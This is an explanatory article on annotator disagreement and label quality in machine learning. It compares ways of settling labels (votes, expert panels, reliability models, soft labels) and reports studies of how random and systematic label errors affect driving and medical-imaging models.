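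A radiologist then read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged images in random order, without seeing the original labels or the flags. The kappa between the radiologist and the original labels was about 0.05 for the flagged images and 0.65 for the unflagged images. Each group was split almost evenly between normal and pneumonia, so these scores correspond to agreement on roughly 53% and 83% of images.

Dakka and colleagues conclude that the flagged images contain too little information for a diagnosis. That is plausible, but one reading by one radiologist cannot establish it. Agreement would also be lower if the original labels were wrong, or if the radiologist and the original labelers used different criteria for pneumonia. If the radiologist had given the same answers on a second reading, poor images would have been a less likely explanation.

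Of the 49 flagged pneumonia cases, 35 (71%) were viral, compared with 13 of the 52 unflagged ones (25%). Viral pneumonia may be harder to see on an X-ray, or the radiologist and the original doctors may have used different thresholds for diagnosing it. Asking the radiologist and the doctors how they recognise it would help to distinguish these explanations.

The method relies on most labels being right. In a test with photographs of cats and dogs, it worked when 30% of the labels in each class were wrong but failed when half were. It would probably also fail if annotators had given every case of one kind the same wrong label, since no label would stand out.

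### Mistakes that everyone shares

The 900 undisputed crops in the invented batch may contain such mistakes. A team can find them with control items, which domain experts answer in advance and annotators label without knowing they are controls. The experts should not be the people who wrote the guideline, and they should answer from the purpose of the label and the original video, not from the written rule.

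Suppose a second safety engineer labels 60 crops, 12 of which show small children on toy scooters. The annotators label all 12 children as scooter riders, because each has a foot on a scooter. The engineer labels them as pedestrians, because the path predictor models riders as travelling along the road at up to 25 kilometres per hour, while small children stop and swerve on the pavement. The annotators followed the rule, so the rule has to change. If only one annotator had been wrong, that person would probably have needed training instead.

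As with agreement checks, the team should choose these items by type, because a random sample of 60 crops has a 55% chance of containing no examples of a type that makes up 1% of the data (0.99⁶⁰). The team can find types to include by reading accident reports and asking experts from different fields.

An outside reference, such as a patient's final diagnosis, can also expose a mistake that annotators share. After Ulvin and colleagues settled their disputes over the brain recordings, the written criteria indicated a certain or possible prolonged seizure in 145 patients, but only 50 of them had one according to the final diagnosis. The criteria missed only three patients who did have one, so their main fault was being too broad. Agreement between readers could not have revealed this. The final diagnoses also needed checking, because they relied partly on earlier readings of the same recordings.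 The researchers had to correct eight diagnoses that those readings had missed.

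## Settling labels when experts disagree

Rewriting a rule removes some disputes but rarely all of them. Training and testing software usually takes one label per object, so a team has to decide what to record for objects that experts still disagree about.

| Method | What it assumes | What it discards | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | most annotators are right, and their errors are independent | the minority's answer | most annotators share a mistake |
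| Senior expert | the expert is right more often than the others | the other annotators' answers | the expert is wrong, or never sees the error |
| Panel discussion | the best argument wins | doubts that remain after the discussion | a confident member persuades the rest, or all share a mistake |
| Reliability model | errors are independent once the true class is known | the possibility that an item has no single right answer | annotators make the same mistakes, or are too few |
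| Soft label | a split vote reflects real doubt about the item | who gave which answer, and why | the split comes from a rule that someone could fix |

### How a vote hides a missing rule

In the invented scooter batch, the guideline had no rule for mobility scooters until a safety engineer decided that their users count as pedestrians. Suppose that before this decision, 70% of annotators would guess "scooter rider", perhaps because of the word "scooter". A single annotator would then mislabel 70% of these crops. A majority vote would mislabel 78% with three annotators (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), 84% with five, and 92% with 11. Adding annotators normally helps correct individual slips, but here it makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

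The vote can also hide the missing rule. With three annotators, 44% of the crops would have two votes for "scooter rider" and one for "pedestrian". The dissenting vote is the only sign that a rule is missing, and the team loses it if they store only the winning label. The model is then trained on that label as if it were as certain as any other.

A vote may also produce no winner. For *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes on a five-step scale, and the researchers discarded any eye that received three different grades. Three different grades span at least two steps, so the rule removes eyes that are especially hard to grade and makes the test easier than work in a clinic. Taking the middle grade would have kept these eyes, although the researchers would still have needed to mark them as doubtful.

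### A senior expert or a panel

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* describes a screening study in Liberia for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Two optometrists graded each patient's images, and a senior retina specialist decided the cases on which they disagreed. This saves the specialist time, but if both optometrists make the same mistake, the specialist never sees it. Suppose each optometrist misses a quarter of the diseased eyes. If their errors are independent, both will miss the disease in about 6% of these eyes. If they overlook the same faint signs, the figure could be as high as 25%. Sending the specialist a random sample of the agreed cases would show which figure is closer.

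A panel can change the reference labels substantially, even when its members are specialists. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 images for retinopathy, then discuss every image on which they differed until they all agreed.

The discussion changed 113 grades (6%) from the majority vote of the same specialists' first grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. The panel classified 210 images as moderate or worse, a common threshold for referring a patient. Under the majority vote, 25 of these (12%) fell below that threshold, including 22 graded as no retinopathy. Yet the weighted kappa between the vote and the panel's consensus was 0.91, which would look reassuring on its own.

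Some disagreements arose because the specialists were applying different rules. They also had to judge macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, from fatty deposits visible in the image. The protocol counted deposits within one disc diameter of the centre, but some specialists had been using two. A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A vote would have settled each image according to how many specialists happened to use each distance. The panel discovered the conflict through discussion and reassessed the affected images. Some inconsistency remained because the labels on the images that the researchers used to tune their model still followed the two-diameter rule.

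The specialists also found that the standard definitions did not clearly separate some grades, such as moderate and severe in an image with many haemorrhages. Many disagreements ended once the specialists agreed on more precise definitions. The panel was therefore useful partly because it filled gaps in the guideline.

Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 differences and attributed 69 (36%) to missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 39 (20%) to artefacts. In 33 of those 39, the ophthalmologists had graded the eye too severely. Dust on a lens can look like disease in many images from the same camera, so several graders can make the same mistake repeatedly.

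These figures are calculated with the panel's consensus as the correct answer, so they do not measure the panel's own errors. The specialists also did not routinely discuss images that all three had graded alike. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* provides some evidence that panels' grades are at least repeatable. Four remote panels agreed with a baseline panel, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96, and the panels that used a rubric based on specific features of the eye needed fewer rounds to reach consensus.

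Panels are expensive, so it makes sense to use them where an error does the most damage. Krause and colleagues adjudicated their test images and 3,737 images for tuning the model, and left more than 1.6 million training images with their existing grades.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A vote gives equal weight to careful and careless annotators. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene worked with patient records, but their method suits any classification task.

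The calculation starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes. The software compares each annotator's answers with these labels to estimate how often that person gives each answer for each true class. It then uses the estimates to recalculate how likely each class is for every item:

> probability of a class ∝ share of items in that class × the chance, for each annotator, of giving the answer they gave if that class is correct

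The software multiplies together the probabilities for all the annotators, scales the results so that they add up to 1 across the classes, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one person in ten is a scooter rider. Annotator A recognises 95% of riders and wrongly marks 1% of pedestrians as riders. B and C each recognise only 50% of riders and wrongly mark 2% of pedestrians. If A says "rider" and the other two say "pedestrian", the majority vote is "pedestrian". The model compares 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0238, for "rider" with 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.0086, for "pedestrian", which gives "rider" a probability of 73%. B and C miss so many riders that their "pedestrian" labels are weak evidence against A's label.

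The Dawid–Skene model can improve considerably on majority vote when annotators miss one class more often than another. In a simulation of such errors from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three labels per item, the model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. Weighting each vote by the annotator's overall reliability did no better than a plain vote, because a single reliability score cannot show which class someone tends to miss. The model also works when annotators label different items, according to *data coding models*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan.

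The simulated annotators made their errors independently, which real ones may not. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), if the two-class model has only the annotators' answers, it needs at least three informative annotators whose answers are independent once the true class is known. A missing rule breaks that independence. Suppose five annotators are each 95% accurate on ordinary riders and pedestrians, and the two classes are equally common. Four of them label a mobility-scooter user "rider", and one correctly answers "pedestrian". The model treats the four answers as independent evidence and calculates odds of 19³, or 6,859 to 1, in favour of the wrong label. It also counts the correct answer as that annotator's error.

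*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example of a similar failure with three language models as annotators, two of which share much of their training data. A method that assumes the annotators are independent chooses the wrong label even when given each annotator's correct accuracy. A team that replaces human annotators with several similar models therefore cannot count on a reliability model to detect their shared mistakes.

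### Combining outlines

Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, applied the same idea to outlines. STAPLE treats each pixel as an item that every annotator has labelled as inside or outside the structure. It estimates each annotator's reliability, gives more weight to the more reliable ones, and calculates the probability that each pixel belongs to the structure.

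In practice, the weights may make little difference. Van Leemput and Sabuncu, in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*, showed mathematically that with many annotators, or with large areas on which everyone agrees, STAPLE amounts to including every pixel that more than a certain share of annotators included. They confirmed this on ten brain structures in scans of 20 people. (The competing outlines came from software that fitted other people's annotated scans to each brain, so the errors may differ from those of doctors drawing by hand.)

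STAPLE often included a pixel when far fewer than half of the outlines contained it. When the analysis covered the whole image, two outlines out of five were enough, and with 37 outlines the threshold fell to about one in seven. The thresholds were low mainly because the background was large, so cropping a scan differently could change the reference outline.

Excluding the areas of agreement moved the threshold much closer to half, but when there were only five outlines, the algorithm in one version failed to find its own model's best solution in 55% of cases. Medical datasets seldom have more than five annotators per scan, so a team should be wary of the reliability scores that STAPLE produces.

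Neither STAPLE nor a vote can determine which of two rules is right. Suppose two of five doctors follow a convention that places the lower border of a lymph-node region further down. STAPLE with a two-in-five threshold would produce their border, and a majority vote would produce the other one. The right border for the treatment has to be chosen on medical grounds, however many doctors are on each side.

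### Eleven consultants and 60 cases

In their study of intensive-care consultants, Sylolypavan and colleagues also examined what happens when models learn from different experts. The 11 consultants, all from one Glasgow hospital, graded 60 hourly records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record listed two drug doses, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. Agreement between the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

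The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's grades. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255, and pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A new patient's grade therefore depended heavily on whose labels the model learned from. Three other types of model gave similar results.

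To score the models, the researchers counted A as correct for patients who left alive, E as correct for those who died, and any other grade as wrong. Because each record has one answer, the F1 score they used is the share of correct answers. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254.

They also tried a selective vote based on "learnability", meaning how well a model can reproduce a consultant's grades. They split the 60 records into five groups, trained a model on one consultant's grades for four groups, and checked its predictions against that consultant's grades for the fifth. Repeating this for each group gave scores from 0.50 to 0.77. They then trained a model on the majority vote of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 (apparently three of them). It reached 0.438 on the Bern records, better than almost all the models trained on a single consultant.

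Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking learnability before combining labels. Low learnability can mean that an expert applies the rules inconsistently, but it can also mean that the expert's reasoning is too complex for a model to learn from 48 records. High learnability may only mean that the reasoning is simple. For example, if a consultant gave every patient grade A, a model could learn those labels perfectly, and it would score 0.5 on the Bern records, higher than the selective vote did.

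Consultants whose labels were learnable did not necessarily agree with each other. One gave the grade C to two of the 60 records and E to six, while another gave C to 22 and E to one. The kappa between their models was only 0.27. There was no record of what happened to the 60 patients, so the researchers could not check which consultant was closer to the truth.

The outcomes are also a poor test of the grades. A consultant could reasonably give a B to a patient who is about to move to an ordinary ward, but the scoring would count that grade as an error. This may have lowered the score for majority voting in particular, because a middle grade can win when opinions are spread out, and only the extreme grades could be scored as correct.

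In a second test, the results depended heavily on the scoring. The researchers used five hourly records for each of 1,064 patients, converted the grades to numbers from 1 to 5, and took a weighted average. When only an average of exactly 1 counted as predicting discharge and one above 4 as predicting death, the more learnable consultants tended to have better models (a correlation of 0.64). They tended to have worse models (−0.51) when averages up to 3 counted as discharge and those of 4 or more as death. The selective vote beat the full vote under both scoring rules, but only slightly under the second.

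The researchers also suggest that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement should settle disputes in intensive care. They could not test this directly because the data were anonymous and did not show who was senior. They relied on the modest correlation (0.51) between learnability and performance on the original Bern records, which is weak evidence about seniority.

The exact scores deserve little weight because there were only 60 training records and most of the models performed poorly. The finding that experts' differences carry over into the models trained on their labels is more convincing, but it concerns inconsistent labels rather than vague guidelines. Sylolypavan and colleagues did not compare different instructions, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to judgement, bias and noise because the consultants were experienced and understood the task.

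For safety-critical systems, they also suggest that an expert panel set control items and that the team exclude experts or models that get too many wrong. This check seems more useful there than learnability.

### Keeping the disagreement as a soft label

A team can also record the disagreement instead of choosing one label, as in the re-annotation of KITTI's pedestrians. Suppose two annotators out of ten think that a dark shape at the roadside is a person. A majority vote would produce the label "no person", whereas a soft label would be 0.2, which developers can treat as a probability and weigh against the harm of each possible mistake, as a guideline's author does when choosing a default.

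That reasoning fails if the split comes from a missing rule. If 70% of annotators label mobility-scooter users as riders, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the engineer wants that label. A model trained on the soft label would make uncertain predictions about a question that has a definite answer. This is less dangerous than making wrong predictions with full confidence, but writing the rule would be better than either.

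Soft labels seem to improve a model's uncertainty estimates more than its accuracy. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people each had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Models trained on soft labels chose the most popular answer 77.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% for models trained on majority votes, a difference that could be due to chance. But the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, compared with 0.49 with majority votes. Label smoothing, a simple technique that makes every label slightly less certain by a fixed amount, did not improve this correlation, because it adds no information about which items are doubtful.

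The benefit depends on having enough annotators. With three per item, Kohli's models achieved 81% of the possible improvement in matching the annotators' split, but only 51% of the possible improvement in recognising which items were disputed. With 20 annotators, they achieved 94% and 89%. These results come from a language task and may not apply to images, but three radiologists per scan are probably too few to show reliably which scans are doubtful.

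Results from medical images suggest the same, although these studies often measure success by how well a model matches its annotators. For *Annotating Ambiguous Images*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) collected about 250,000 judgements of 3,761 vertebrae from trained annotators without medical qualifications. In the version they recommend for this task, the gap between the model's predictions and the overall split in the annotators' judgements (measured by KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match) fell from 0.86 with one judgement per image to 0.20 with three and 0.16 with ten. The split came from the same group of annotators, so a close match does not show that a doctor would agree.

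It is more useful for a clinic to know whether a model can identify the images it should leave to specialists. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) trained models on several experts' ratings of damage to the vocal folds. The soft-label model had the lowest error rate when it graded only the 20% to 75% of images it was most confident about and could leave the rest to specialists, but a competing method did better when nearly all the images had to be graded.

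A team that cannot afford many annotators for every image can collect soft labels for a small set and use them to adjust the model's confidence after training. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that adjusting to majority votes instead makes the model overconfident wherever annotators really disagree, although the paper had to simulate annotators for its medical images. *TwinTrack* (2026) used real annotators to adjust the confidence of a model that outlines structures in CT scans, without retraining it. The adjustment used 40 scans that five experts had each outlined. On 64 other scans, adjusting to the experts' average gave better overall results than adjusting to one expert's outlines or to each expert's separately. This was partly to be expected, because most of the measures scored agreement with several experts.

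## What inconsistent labels do to a trained model

Some wrong labels will reach the training set however carefully a team settles its disputes. The harm they do depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. With enough data, a model can average out random errors, but it learns systematic errors as if they were part of the task.

### Why random errors tend to cancel out

Suppose a model has to decide whether each object in an image is a pedestrian. Let *p* be the probability that the object is one, given what the image shows. Careless annotators flip labels at random, from yes to no or from no to yes, at a rate *r*. An object then gets the label "pedestrian" either because it is one and nobody flipped the label, or because it isn't one and somebody did:

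> probability of a "pedestrian" label = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*

A model that fits the labels perfectly gives each object this probability as its score. If *r* is 0.2, an obvious pedestrian scores 0.8 instead of 1, and an obvious lamp post scores 0.2 instead of 0. As long as *r* is below one half, the score is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is, so a detector that reports every object that scores above 0.5 makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels.

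Random errors still bring every score closer to the threshold, multiplying its distance by 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the error rate. The model therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many labels to put a borderline object on the right side with the same confidence. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

The decisions stay the same only if the threshold is one half, which is rarely the best choice for safety. A team might want the car to react to anything with at least a 10% chance of being a pedestrian. If the error rate *r* is 0.2, the model gives even a lamp post a score of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.1 would make the car react to everything. The equivalent threshold is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, which the team can calculate only if it knows *r*.

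The errors also have to be equally common in both directions. Annotators probably overlook pedestrians more often than they label ones that aren't there. If they miss 30% and add no false ones, an object with probability *p* of being a pedestrian gets a score of 0.7*p*, so *p* must be at least 0.71 for the score to reach 0.5. The detector still finds obvious pedestrians, but it misses a half-hidden figure with a 60% chance of being one.

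### When most annotators guess wrong

Suppose the application needs scooter riders labelled as pedestrians, as under Waymo's rules, but the guideline doesn't mention them. If one annotator labels each image and only 40% of annotators choose "pedestrian" for a rider, the error rate for riders is 60%, above the limit of one half. A perfectly fitted model then gives riders a "pedestrian" score near 0.4 and, at a threshold of 0.5, misses all of them.

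More data does not help and may hurt. A model that learned whichever answer was more common among the riders in its training set would have a 32% chance of learning "pedestrian" by luck with five riders, but only about a 2% chance with 100. Majority voting also makes the problem worse, as it did for the people on mobility scooters.

Missing every rider barely changes the average score. If riders make up 1% of pedestrians, recall falls by at most one percentage point. A detector that finds 95% of 10,000 pedestrians finds 9,500. If it misses all 100 riders but still finds 95% of the others, it finds 9,405, a recall of 94.05%. A team could easily mistake this drop for chance variation between training runs.

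The rule does this damage only if the model can tell riders from walkers. A distant rider a dozen pixels high may look the same as a walker, and the model will then give both the high score it learned to give walkers. As cameras and models improve, the model can distinguish riders more reliably and so reproduce the annotators' mistake more closely.

### What a lower threshold recovers

Lowering the threshold below 0.4 would recover the riders but also accept everything else with a similar score. Suppose the images contain 100 riders who score about 0.4, and 500 blurred or half-hidden shapes that score between 0.35 and 0.5, with an average of 0.4. If the scores are accurate, 200 of these shapes are pedestrians and 300 are not. A threshold of 0.35 recovers the 100 riders and the 200 other pedestrians, but adds 300 false alarms, some of which may make the car brake unnecessarily.

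That may be a good trade-off for a car that drives slowly through crowded streets, but a clear rule would have let the model detect the riders without the false alarms. A lower threshold also works only if enough annotators guessed correctly. If 5% had labelled riders as pedestrians, the threshold would have to be below 0.05, and if none had, no threshold would separate riders from the background.

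Thresholds are also hard to choose if the model's scores are inaccurate. Penquitt and colleagues tried to improve the scores by fine-tuning two detectors on soft labels instead of the winning answers. RT-DETR's confidence scores became slightly more accurate on all four datasets, but YOLOv8's improved on only two.

### Experiments with artificial errors

Researchers usually study label errors by deliberately corrupting good labels. When the errors are random, models can tolerate a surprising number of them. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained two classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first, trained on the original labels, was 73.8% accurate, and the second, trained with half of the labels wrong, was 74.8% accurate. Peng and Jin attribute the slight rise to the second model's extra training, which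 they added so that it would see as many correct labels as the first.

The number of classes helps explain this. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over 999 other classes, the correct label is still about 1,000 times as common as any particular wrong one. With *n* classes, the labels carry some information until the error rate reaches (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is one half for two classes. *rSDNet* (2026) proves a limit on how much evenly spread errors can harm one family of training methods, provided the error rate is below this value. Safety decisions often involve only a few classes, so they have less of this protection.

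The amount of data matters too. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller collection with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 61.7% when half the labels were randomly wrong.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares random and patterned errors at equal rates in sorting text into 12 topics. The random errors could change a label to any other topic. The patterned errors changed it to the topic that models most often confused with the right one, for example from login questions to password questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of error lowered the accuracy of Laya, a fine-tuned text model, and of a simpler classifier based on word frequencies.

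| Classifier | Wrong labels | Loss from random errors | Loss from errors between similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 20% | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Word frequencies | 20% | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Word frequencies | 40% | 19.5 | 35.1 |

The Laya figures come from single training runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even at 40%, the correct topic was more common than the wrong one, so a perfectly fitted model would have lost no accuracy. Real models learn from limited data, which makes it hard to separate two similar topics when their labels are split 60–40. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a similar result, in which errors that favoured particular classes lowered accuracy by up to about 20% when 20% of the labels were wrong.

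Systematic errors can do less damage than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained models on ratings given on an ordered scale. Shifting ratings consistently up or down hardly affected performance on clean data, because the shift preserved the order of the items and the model could adjust the cut-off points between grades. Random errors did steadily more damage as they became more common. A missing rule about scooter riders, however, changes the labels of only one group, and no general adjustment can reverse that.

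Most of this research may also use the wrong measure for safety. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out that methods for handling wrong labels mostly aim to improve overall accuracy and do not account for cases where one kind of error is worse than another.

### Three sets of rules for the same street images

The most relevant driving experiment changed the labelling rules themselves. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, relabelled the vehicles in KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 frames from KITTI. This is the project whose 15-pixel minimum and 3-pixel tolerance caused such trouble with small vehicles. They compared the original labels with three new sets:

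- The "strict" set excluded vehicles less than 15 pixels wide or high, and those less than 20% visible.
- The "inclusive" set contained every vehicle that the annotator could identify. It had the same rules for drawing boxes as the strict set, but no minimum size or visibility.
- The "cleaned" set was the original set without the boxes that contained no vehicle, surrounded a completely hidden one or duplicated another box.

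They trained three detectors on each of the four sets and tested each of the 12 resulting models on all four, which gave 48 scores. The table shows the mAP50 for two of the four sets of test labels.

| Detector | Test labels | Trained on original | Trained on strict | Trained on inclusive | Trained on cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | inclusive | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.853 | 0.796 |
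| YOLOv5 | inclusive | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.844 | 0.776 |
| DETR | inclusive | 0.646 | 0.664 | 0.755 | 0.607 |
| Faster R-CNN | original | 0.802 | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.806 |
| YOLOv5 | original | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| DETR | original | 0.661 | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.630 |

Chan and colleagues report gains of up to 9% in mAP50. That matches the rise in YOLOv5's score on the inclusive test labels, from 0.753 to 0.844. Their full results include a larger gain for DETR, which scored 0.605 on the strict test labels after training on the original labels and 0.752 after training on the inclusive ones. YOLOv5 has identical scores on three of the four test sets whether it was trained on the original or the strict labels. This may be a copying error, so its results for strict training deserve little weight.

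Training on the inclusive labels produced the best model in 10 of the 12 combinations of detector and test set, and a better model than training on the strict labels in all 12. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that strict criteria benefit training. The strict labels improved Faster R-CNN and DETR on the strict and inclusive test sets but made both worse on the original and cleaned ones.

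The inclusive set probably did better because it had more training boxes, as the researchers acknowledge. It had 6,025, compared with 4,384 in the strict set and 4,302 in the original, and many of the extra boxes were around small vehicles. The experiment therefore suggests that excluding recognisable objects from training is a mistake. It did not test whether more clearly worded rules produce better labels, so it is not really an argument for vague ones.

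Removing wrong boxes did not reliably help either. DETR scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on all four test sets when trained on the cleaned labels instead of the original ones. YOLOv5 improved slightly on all four, and Faster R-CNN improved on two and got worse on two. Chan and colleagues suggest that DETR did worse because it needs a lot of training data and had fewer boxes to learn from, or because the wrong boxes had helped it generalise. The first explanation seems more natural, but cleaning removed only 6% of the training boxes. The researchers trained each detector only once on each set of labels, so chance may explain some of the difference.

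The labels are also uncertain. The researchers relabelled the frames by hand within the project, and one of them made the inclusive set. No second person labelled the same frames to measure agreement, although the researchers estimate that about 10% of the labels were open to interpretation. The box counts suggest some inconsistency. Anything that qualified for the strict set should also have been identifiable, yet the test frames have 2,889 strict boxes and only 2,852 inclusive ones.

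Using one annotator may also have favoured the inclusive rule. One person is likely to judge fairly consistently which distant vehicles are identifiable. Ten annotators would each judge this differently, so the same rule might produce much less consistent labels.

Including doubtful objects can also help when software produces the labels. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) used existing detectors to label the Pascal VOC photographs, then trained a small detector on those labels. With one labelling model, a medium confidence threshold gave the labels that best matched human ones, with an F1 score of 0.785, and the small detector reached an mAP50 of 0.681. A lower threshold added many wrong boxes and reduced the F1 score to 0.715, but the small detector's mAP50 rose to 0.715. With another labelling model, however, only 24% of the boxes were right at the lower threshold, and the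 small detector did worse than with the medium threshold.

### Models learn a dataset's conventions

A detector trained under one set of labelling rules can score poorly when tested under another. Penquitt and colleagues found no published labelling policy for KITTI, so they wrote their own after inspecting the data. They trained three detectors on KITTI's original labels and on new labels that followed their policy. Compared with training on the original labels, training on the new ones raised average precision by 28 to 34 percentage points when they tested on the new labels, and lowered it by 36 to 44 points when they tested on the original ones. In Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, where the two sets of labels were more alike, no change exceeded 3 points.

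The KITTI figures show how thoroughly a model learns which objects to leave out. They cannot show which model is better. Penquitt and colleagues say that determining this would take a third set of labels or a different task. The new labels followed different rules, but they also came from different people, who used different tools and cast many more votes per object.

Conflicting conventions cause problems for teams that pool datasets. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) notes that Ford F-Series pickups are labeled as cars in the Argoverse driving dataset but sometimes as trucks in nuScenes. In *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues built a model that converts labels from one dataset's rules to another's. For example, it splits Waymo's single box around a cyclist into the separate rider and bicycle boxes that Cityscapes requires.

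Kennerley and colleagues took 3,000 images from each of Cityscapes, nuImages and Waymo. A detector trained only on the Cityscapes images scored an average precision of 55.2 on that dataset. Adding the other images with converted labels raised the score to 59.6, but some of that gain must come from having more images. A fairer comparison is with a detector trained on the same images, but with a model's predictions replacing the human labels on the extra ones. That detector scored 56.9. The researchers did not report results for merging the datasets without converting the labels, so the experiment does not measure the harm from conflicting rules.

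Sometimes a difference in rules hardly matters. *A multicentre benchmark dataset for comprehensive landmark-based fetal ultrasound biometry* combines scans from several collections. In one, the measurement of the baby's head runs from the inner edge of the skull to the outer edge, and in the others it runs from outer edge to outer edge. A model trained on one of the outer-to-outer collections did better on the inner-to-outer collection than on another outer-to-outer one, so differences between the scans themselves seem to have mattered more than the rule.

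### Deliberately wrong boxes on dental X-rays

Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, tested how the size of labeled boxes affects a detector of calculus, or hardened plaque. One dentist boxed the calculus on 1,746 X-rays (the paper's abstract gives 2,584), and a second checked the boxes. The researchers then resized the boxes by computer, trained a YOLOv5 detector on each version, and compared each with one trained on the accurate boxes, which had an mAP50 of 0.77.

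One experiment simulated three annotators who each labelled a third of the images. The first drew accurate boxes, the second drew them too large, and the third drew them too small. When the model was tested on accurate labels, errors of 10% or 20% in box area made no significant difference. Errors of 30% lowered the mAP50 to 0.76, which was statistically significant but would hardly matter in practice. The oversized and undersized boxes probably cancelled out, so the model learned a size in between.

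Consistent errors did far more harm. When every training box had twice the correct area, the mAP50 on accurate labels fell to 0.24. Much of this drop follows from the geometry. A box with twice the area and the same centre has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the correct box, so a detector that learned the wrong size perfectly would be right at the threshold for a match.

The detector still learned to recognize calculus from oversized boxes. When Büttner and colleagues examined which parts of an image influenced one of its predictions, the calculus remained important even with training boxes that had 100 times the correct area. An engineer who knew that every box was twice the correct size could shrink the predictions and recover much of the lost performance, much as the rating models adjusted to a uniform shift. Boxes that were too small were harder to learn from, probably because they cut off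 part of an already tiny object.

These errors were simpler than human ones because the boxes kept their correct centres, and no annotator missed any calculus or marked something else by mistake. Büttner and colleagues cite earlier tests, on tasks such as drone detection, in which missing boxes were especially harmful. They also used only one type of detector and patients from a single German clinic.

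### Retraining on different radiologists' labels

Nomura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists for training data*, used real differences between annotators. They started with two programs, each trained on 50 scans. One finds lung nodules in CT scans, and the other finds aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. For each task, 12 radiologists separately labelled another 75 scans, and the researchers retrained a copy of the program on each radiologist's labels. They then did the same with 75 more scans. The test set was 100 scans labelled by experienced radiologists.

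More data usually helped, but retraining on the labels of four of the 12 radiologists made the nodule program worse. Three of the four were board-certified specialists, and the researchers found no direct link between a radiologist's experience and the program's performance. As with the intensive-care models, the result depended on who had labeled the training data.

Combining the labels of several radiologists did not solve the problem. For lung nodules, combined labels tended to give better results than one person's labels, but the difference was not significant. For aneurysms, they gave significantly worse results, both for all radiologists together and for the trainees alone.

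Nomura and colleagues think this is partly because radiologists miss many aneurysms. In their earlier work, radiologists found only 64% of them. If misses are independent, keeping only the aneurysms marked by both of two radiologists would retain just 41% of the real ones. The researchers' "voting" method, which keeps a mark only if at least one of the first two radiologists made it and the third agrees, would retain 56%, compared with 70% for a true majority vote. Keeping every aneurysm marked by either of two radiologists would retain 87%, but this did not perform significantly better than the other methods, so missed aneurysms cannot be the whole explanation.

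Borderline cases may also have contributed to the variation. In each batch, ten of the scans without target lesions contained something similar, such as a nodule under 6 millimetres or a harmless widening of an artery. A radiologist who marked these would have taught the program to report findings that the test counted as false alarms. The study did not vary the instructions, so it cannot show whether a clearer rule would have helped. It also does not report repeated training runs on the same labels, which would have shown how much of the variation was due to chance.

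### Few experiments change the guideline

Practitioners are confident that unclear guidelines harm models, and Saeeda and colleagues list lower stability and poorer generalisation among the consequences. To test this directly, researchers would give comparable groups of annotators different guidelines for the same data, train a model on each group's labels and compare the models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with driving or medical images.

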